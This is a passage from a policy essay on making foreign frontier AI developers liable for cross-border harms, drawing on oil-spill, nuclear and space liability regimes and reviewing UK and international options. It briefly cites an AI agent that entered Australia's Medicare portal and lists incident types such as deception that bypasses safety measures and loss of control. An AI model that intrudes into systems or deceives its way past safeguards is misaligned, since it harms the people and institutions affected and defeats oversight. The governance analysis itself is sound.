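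The effect of ship design is easier to measure, because researchers can compare different ships under the same laws. Yip, Talley and Jin (2011) did this with accidents in US waters and estimated that double hulls reduced the average size of a spill by 62 per cent for tankers and 20 per cent for barges. Their study did not separate the effect of liability from that of inspection. Separating them would require similar ships that faced the same inspections but different liability rules. Such ships are hard to find, because one tanker may visit countries with several sets of rules in a year. Nuclear power has the same problem, because US reactor owners face both federal inspection and liability.

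The oil record is good evidence that governments can collect money from an industry and use it to pay foreign victims. It does not show how many AI accidents a similar law would prevent. Even a reliable estimate of how many tanker accidents the oil rules prevented would be a poor guide, because engineers know how to build a stronger hull but do not yet know how to make an AI agent dependably safe.

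### Cosmos 954

The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes a country that launches an object liable for damage the object causes on the ground, even if the country was not at fault, with no limit on the amount. This also applies to private launches, which gives governments a financial reason to supervise them. The United States, for example, licenses commercial launches and requires the companies to carry insurance.

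On 24 January 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 fell on northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris from its nuclear reactor. Canada complained that the Soviet Union had not warned it before the satellite came down. The search and clean-up cost Canada almost C$14 million, of which it claimed about C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million.

Canada recovered about half of its claim and a fifth of its costs, even though everyone knew whose satellite it was. The convention covers death, injury, and loss of or damage to property, but it does not expressly mention the cost of searching for debris and removing it, so it was less clear whether that cost counted as damage. A hospital that spends $3 million restoring its records could face a similar dispute.

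Victims who use this procedure also need their own government to bring the claim. If negotiations fail, either side can ask for a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both have agreed to that. Eight years after the Cosmos 954 crash, lawyers considered the case as a precedent for claims over Chernobyl. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* reported that they saw crucial differences between the two cases and thought the claims had little chance of success.

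### How similar is frontier AI?

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies and could cause very large losses to outsiders. The small number of companies makes it easier to identify whom to regulate, but harder to share the cost of a disaster. Price-Anderson spreads $15 billion over 95 reactors. To raise the same amount, the six companies in the White House accord would each have to contribute $2.5 billion, possibly after the disaster had damaged their own businesses.

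The comparison works best for a model that a developer runs on its own computers. The developer can monitor the model and shut it down, much as an operator controls a reactor. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if they failed to provide adequate security. A similar rule could make a developer liable if it stored a model's parameters carelessly and a criminal stole them and used them to cause harm.

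Open-weight models do not fit this pattern, because a published model can have thousands of operators. Tran considers deciding whom to hold liable one of the hardest problems in borrowing from nuclear law. Many companies that build services on these models are small, particularly in poorer countries, and could not pay for the damage from a disaster. The original developer may have more money but no control over the copies.

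The difficulty of proving causation also varies. Investigators can match spilled oil to a ship's cargo, and an AI agent's logs may link it to an intrusion just as clearly. Causation is harder to prove when people misuse AI or when it gradually damages public knowledge. Nuclear law still requires victims to show that the accident caused their loss, which is difficult for cancers that appear decades after exposure and could have other causes.

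AI also changes much faster than ships or reactors. If a treaty took 18 years to update, many generations of models would appear in the meantime. Kierans and colleagues suggest learning from aviation, where software developers must document their work throughout a program's life so that regulators can check it. They argue that these requirements have not stifled innovation. But aviation regulators approve software for a defined job on a particular aircraft, whereas a frontier model can do many jobs and its developer may change it within weeks.

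### The case against copying nuclear law

The strongest reason for the Price-Anderson liability limit in 1957 was that companies would not build reactors without it. Frontier AI developers have raised very large sums without a similar limit, so a government that offered one could give up victims' rights for little in return. Using public money to cover the largest losses would also be harder to justify for AI. Tran warns that the public could bear the losses while companies keep the profits, and notes that the public benefit of commercial AI is less clear than that of vaccines or energy.

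Kierans and colleagues view the model more favourably, suggesting that a limit on liability could persuade developers to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily, with a federal body to certify them. Price-Anderson is weak evidence for this, because reactor owners need a federal licence and must follow safety rules whether or not they want the limit.

Nuclear treaties also replace most other legal claims, which could leave some victims worse off. The hospital in Lyon can currently seek full compensation under French law. Under a treaty that capped liability, it might receive a fraction of its loss from a fund shared with thousands of other victims. It might also have to sue in California if the treaty treated the location of the developer's computers as the place of the accident. The nuclear rule exists mainly to divide limited money fairly, which is unnecessary for a $10 million loss that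 the developer can easily pay.

The oil rules are a better starting point for accidents of that size. The hospital could claim in France without proving fault and collect directly from an insurer, and a fund could pay if the developer's cover ran out. Member countries would have to enforce the judgment. The treaty would still have to define an AI accident and specify who pays into the fund. Governments could base contributions on revenue or computing power, much as the oil funds base theirs on the quantity of oil a company receives.

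Such a fund would do little for people harmed by developers whose governments had not joined it. Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make agreement on liability difficult, since each may prefer to protect its own industry. Both countries have joined the nuclear notification convention, so a duty to warn of accidents may be easier to negotiate than liability rules.

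## Policy analysis: can national rules reach foreign developers?

A treaty that binds both the United States and China may take years, so a country that wants protection sooner has to start with its own laws. Analysing those laws can show which companies they bind and what a company gains or loses by complying, but not how a rival government will respond. The UK, which has no frontier AI statute and depends mostly on foreign developers, is a useful example.

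### Ten gaps in UK law

On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's rules for frontier AI. These are in the first column of the table, and the other columns cover what would happen if Parliament closed each gap with an ordinary domestic law.

| Gap | What a UK law could do about a foreign developer | What it could not reach |
|---|---|---|
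| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Set a standard for models sold in the UK | Standards for models sold elsewhere |
| No legal power to access models | Make access a condition of sale | Models the company does not sell in the UK |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Require an audit, or accept a foreign one | Developers that would rather leave the market |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Bind work in UK offices and data centres | Work abroad |
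| No safety evidence required before release | Delay release in the UK | Release elsewhere |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Require reports from companies with UK customers | Developers with no UK business |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Stop sales in the UK | Attackers using the model abroad |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Bind developers and hosting companies in the UK | Parameters published abroad |
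| Inadequate liability and redress | Make it easier to sue in UK courts | Assets abroad, without a foreign court's help |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protect staff in the UK | Staff in California or China |

Most of these powers depend on the developer wanting British customers. The UK also has some influence because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. A UK law could apply to the people and computers in those buildings whether or not the company sells to British customers, although the company could move sensitive work elsewhere.

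The AI Security Institute (AISI) currently relies on companies' cooperation. The committee points out that this does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Another parliamentary report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), found that UK law does not target the companies that create AI systems, and that these companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. A British council could therefore have to pay for harm that only a foreign developer could have prevented.

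A government can try to influence foreign developers with several tools, which affect different channels of harm.

| Tool | Channels it affects | Channels it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on market access | Software flaws and agents, if the conditions cover the whole company | Open-weight models published abroad; most competition between developers |
| Purchasing rules | Agents and software flaws, in systems the government buys | Open-weight models from other suppliers; competition |
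| Recognition of foreign tests | Agents and hacking ability, as far as tests reveal them; competition, by making careful releases cheaper | Open-weight models already published |
| Export controls | Open-weight models and agents from the targeted country, by slowing their development | Software flaws and agents from the exporting country; competition, which controls may intensify |
| Agreement between states | Potentially all four | Developers in countries that stay out |

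### Conditions on access to the market

Setting conditions on market access sometimes works quickly. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had added privacy information and age checks. But companies can also withdraw a service or feature. In February 2025, after the British government had reportedly demanded access to encrypted files, Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in the UK.

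Whether a foreign developer complies with a country's rules or leaves its market depends largely on what that market is worth to it. Suppose a developer makes $300 million a year in profit from British customers. It will spend $40 million on better monitoring to keep them, but it will not delay a worldwide release by a month if that costs $1 billion. The EU's economy is about five times as large as the UK's. If the developer's profits there are also five times as large, at $1.5 billion, it will accept the delay. The UK would therefore have more influence if it adopted conditions similar to the EU's than if it wrote its own.

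Even a company that complies may do so only for British users. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests usually changes it everywhere, but a developer can switch a filter on in one country and leave it off in another. A criminal abroad could then use the unfiltered service to attack a British hospital. To prevent this, Parliament would have to make access to the UK market depend on how the company behaves worldwide, including how it contains its internal agents. Such a rule would be harder to enforce, and a developer that withheld a model from the UK, as Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, might not need that access.

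### Buying power

A government can also write its conditions into contracts. It could buy only from developers that accept the jurisdiction of English courts, allow audits, report incidents within a day and pay for damage their models cause. This would solve part of the problem the human rights committee found, because the developer could no longer pass all the liability to the public body using its model. A contract would also settle in advance some of the questions about duty and jurisdiction that make private cross-border claims difficult.

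The protection is limited to what the contract covers. Australia's health department did not need to be an OpenAI customer for an OpenAI agent to enter the Medicare portal. A buyer that badly wants a product also has little power to set terms. In mid-2026 British banks were asking for access to Mythos, so demanding unlimited liability might only have delayed their access.

### Recognising another country's tests

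Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes this for frontier models where the two countries' requirements and methods are equivalent. Under the proposal, governments would first agree on test specifications, standards of evidence and evaluators' qualifications, and run joint exercises.

Suppose ten countries each require the same $500,000 test. If no country recognises another's results, the developer pays $5 million and may have to wait for the slowest tester. If nine countries accept the tenth's result, the developer pays $500,000, but a mistake by that one tester exposes all ten countries. As a compromise, each of the nine could repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the test. The total work would equal 2.8 full tests, and the nine countries together would recheck about 87 per cent of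 the items at least once (1 − 0.8^9).

Aviation shows why some repetition of safety assessments across countries is worthwhile. Regulators around the world relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the agency had delegated much of the work to Boeing. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. European regulators then made their own assessment before letting the aircraft fly again.

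Governments have begun to prepare for recognition. In the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, states and companies agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include Google, Meta, xAI, the UK, the United States or China, but the call remains open to new supporters. The published versions differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian text omits it.

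The UK's contribution would be AISI, whose expertise Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered to other countries, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). But a country that relied on AISI's tests would depend on developers' willingness to let AISI run them. A statutory right of access would make AISI's results more useful both in the UK and abroad.

### Export controls

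Export controls restrict the supplies a foreign developer needs rather than the products it sells. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which makes it harder for Chinese developers to train and run large models. The UK does not make the most advanced AI chips, so it has little to withhold. It is more likely to be affected by other countries' controls, as it was in June when the US directive cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

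Export controls on models have a large gap because export law generally does not restrict information that is already public. A developer that publishes its model's parameters can therefore send them anywhere without a licence. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

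Chip controls also complicate cooperation. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept chip controls out of the September talks with China on AI incidents. Leaving them out made a narrow agreement easier but removed one of the main things each side could have offered the other. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* rates the benefits of international cooperation as lower or mixed for chip distribution, but strong for overseeing the companies that rent out computing power.

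### What international law already requires

A state already has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. Okwori (2026), in *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, traces the duty to the Trail smelter arbitration and argues that, for harm done through computer networks, it includes a duty to monitor. The standard, called due diligence, requires a government to take reasonable steps to prevent such harm. A government that has done so is not responsible merely because harm occurred.

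The UK once won a case on this basis. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. Albania did not pay compensation until the 1990s.

An article in Just Security points out that most international rules are general enough to cover new technology. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' warnings about AI warrant urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. One starting point is due diligence, under which a country harmed by an American AI agent could argue that the US government knew such agents had broken into foreign systems, had the means to require monitoring and warnings, and did too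 little. The US government could answer that its voluntary accord was a reasonable response to an uncertain risk.

Britain would find this argument awkward to make because it said in a 2021 statement on international law in cyberspace that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific due diligence rule there. It would also need a court to hear the claim, and neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so each could usually refuse to take part. The due diligence duty is more useful as a basis for diplomatic requests, such as asking for the logs of an AI agent that entered a British network, than as a way to get compensation.

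### Incident notice between the US and China

In September 2026, the United States proposed a system for telling China about AI incidents that could threaten national security, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, both governments said they would set up a communication channel for incidents and hold a dialogue in or by November. The passages from their announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) don't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

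Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Four days later the White House announced its accord with AI companies. The American position is therefore still changing, though so far it has moved towards voluntary commitments.

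A commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy suggests that a shared definition could include theft of a model's parameters, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failure of biological safeguards, deception that bypasses safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits, and significant loss of control. Companies would report such incidents within about 72 hours. This only loosely matches practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health, as the commentary claims it would, because the nuclear convention requires notification "forthwith" and the International Health Regulations give a government 24 hours after it has assessed an event. The EU's 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches of personal data is a closer match.

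"Behaviour outside intended limits" would probably cover the Medicare intrusion, though most of the other categories might not. Under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August instead of 10 September. The same phrase could cover an agent that deletes the wrong file, so governments would need a threshold of harm to avoid thousands of trivial reports. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia unless one of those governments had told it about the intrusion.

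Microsoft proposes arrangements that more countries could join: compatible incident categories, a common set of facts to report, a contact point in each country, secure channels and cross-border exercises. It would also separate compulsory reports of critical incidents from protected sharing of near misses, which might reduce companies' fear that frank reports will be used in lawsuits. Microsoft sells cloud computing and is a major investor in OpenAI, so it has an interest in rules that large companies can easily follow, though a contact point and a standard form would cost very little.

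### A convention in 2027

In 2027, the UK takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Alongside its report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a call for evidence on how the UK could use the presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety and security.

On 30 November Burnham said he wants a "Manchester Compact" from the G20, based on four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI plans to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

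These principles include disclosure and verification but do not mention compensation. They also come from a government whose own law has no equivalent duties. Burnham could make the offer more credible by first introducing a bill to show other governments what Britain was prepared to impose on the developers within its reach. G20 declarations are not legally binding, so a compact would also be weaker than the convention the committee has in mind.

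Some national leaders support going further. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) proposes mandatory testing before deployment, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed it when it appeared on 21 September, but the leaders of the United States, China and the UK had not. A convention among the signatories could help them share tests and warnings, but it would bind few of the leading developers.

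A convention also could not demand proof that a model is safe. AISI told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Governments could still agree to report incidents and repeat one another's tests, and could add limits on computing later if verification methods improve.

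### Do one-sided rules handicap the countries that adopt them?

The Associated Press reported in *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, saying a slowdown would help China catch up. If American developers had to wait while Chinese developers did not, Americans would face the drawbacks of the delay and might still be exposed to dangerous models from China.

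The size of the handicap depends on what a rule delays. If the nearest rival is four months behind, a 30-day review before release could shorten the leader's sales lead by a quarter. But its researchers can work on the next model during the review, so its technical lead need not shrink. An incident report or a $1 million audit would cost far less than the delay. Limits on research could have a larger effect. Microsoft wants graduated limits on AI systems that carry out AI research with little human involvement. If only one country imposed these, its developers could fall behind on the next model as well as the current one.

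UK conditions on sales would apply equally to British, American and Chinese companies, so they would not disadvantage domestic developers in the home market. The greater danger is that foreign companies would release their best models in Britain late or not at all. British defenders would then lose useful tools while attackers elsewhere kept them.

Some developers may want common rules. Burnham told MPs that people in leading AI companies had said intervention was needed, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Such remarks are a reason to seek agreement, because a company can sincerely support a rule for everyone while refusing to act alone. But they are weak evidence of what the company would accept in a bill. It is also unclear from Xi's statement whether China would match an American limit, ignore it or use the time to catch up. Audits and incident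 reports are worth adopting even if China ignores them, but limits on research are much harder to justify without an agreement that both sides can check.

### Open-weight models beyond the reach of all three instruments

Once a foreign developer publishes a model's parameters, a British regulator cannot recall them. The developer may never learn how people misuse the model, and a victim may find nobody worth suing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects the low cost of Chinese open-weight models to speed up their adoption, so foreign systems could become widely embedded in the British economy.

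The UK can still regulate businesses that host or deploy these models, and require them to test a model and report incidents. Companies that rent out computing power can check who their large customers are, as Microsoft recommends. Many users of large models would have to rent, because the models are difficult to run at home. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has about 400 billion parameters, so it needs roughly 400 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes one byte. Five H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes each, would leave no memory to spare, so a user needs at least six, which cost about $180,000 at $30,000 each.

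This would deter casual criminals more than organised ones. A well-funded gang can afford the chips, compression can halve the memory needed, and smaller models keep improving. Foreign cloud companies might not check their customers either. The objection is therefore largely right about capable attackers. Only the developer's own government can require tests before publication, so China's participation in any convention is more valuable to the UK than another agreement among countries with few developers.

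### Would resilience protect people better?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means making hospitals, networks and other systems better able to withstand harm and recover from it. A stronger version of the argument is that governments should put resilience ahead of rules on developers. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack without any foreign government's agreement, whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or none.

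The latest UK budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The need seems to be growing. Burnham said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though part of the rise could be due to victims getting better at recognising them.

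Whether rules on developers or resilience would prevent more harm depends on which models attackers use. Suppose Britain faces 100 serious attacks a year, and that rules on developers would prevent half of those that use closed models, while resilience would prevent 30 per cent of all attacks. The rules would then prevent more attacks only if more than 60 of the 100 used closed models.

| Attacks that use closed models | Remaining with rules only | Remaining with resilience only | Remaining with both |
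|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| 80 of 100 | 60 | 70 | 42 |

Nobody has published reliable figures for these shares, so it is premature to claim that resilience would always do more. The calculation also treats the two approaches as independent, although resilience often needs information from developers. A hospital cannot install a fix for a flaw that only a foreign company and its partners know about. Rules that require a warning, or that delay a dangerous model's release, would give defenders time to prepare. Resilience also has limits. Backups can restore a hospital's records, but they would do little in a pandemic caused by an engineered virus.

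Resilience is still the most dependable choice for a country with little influence over developers, because the country can start building it without their consent. The British plans have an obvious gap in protecting the government's own services. Attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions in late November, probably with the help of AI tools, yet the bill does not commit the government to applying its new rules to those services. Ministers have promised only to review whether it should.
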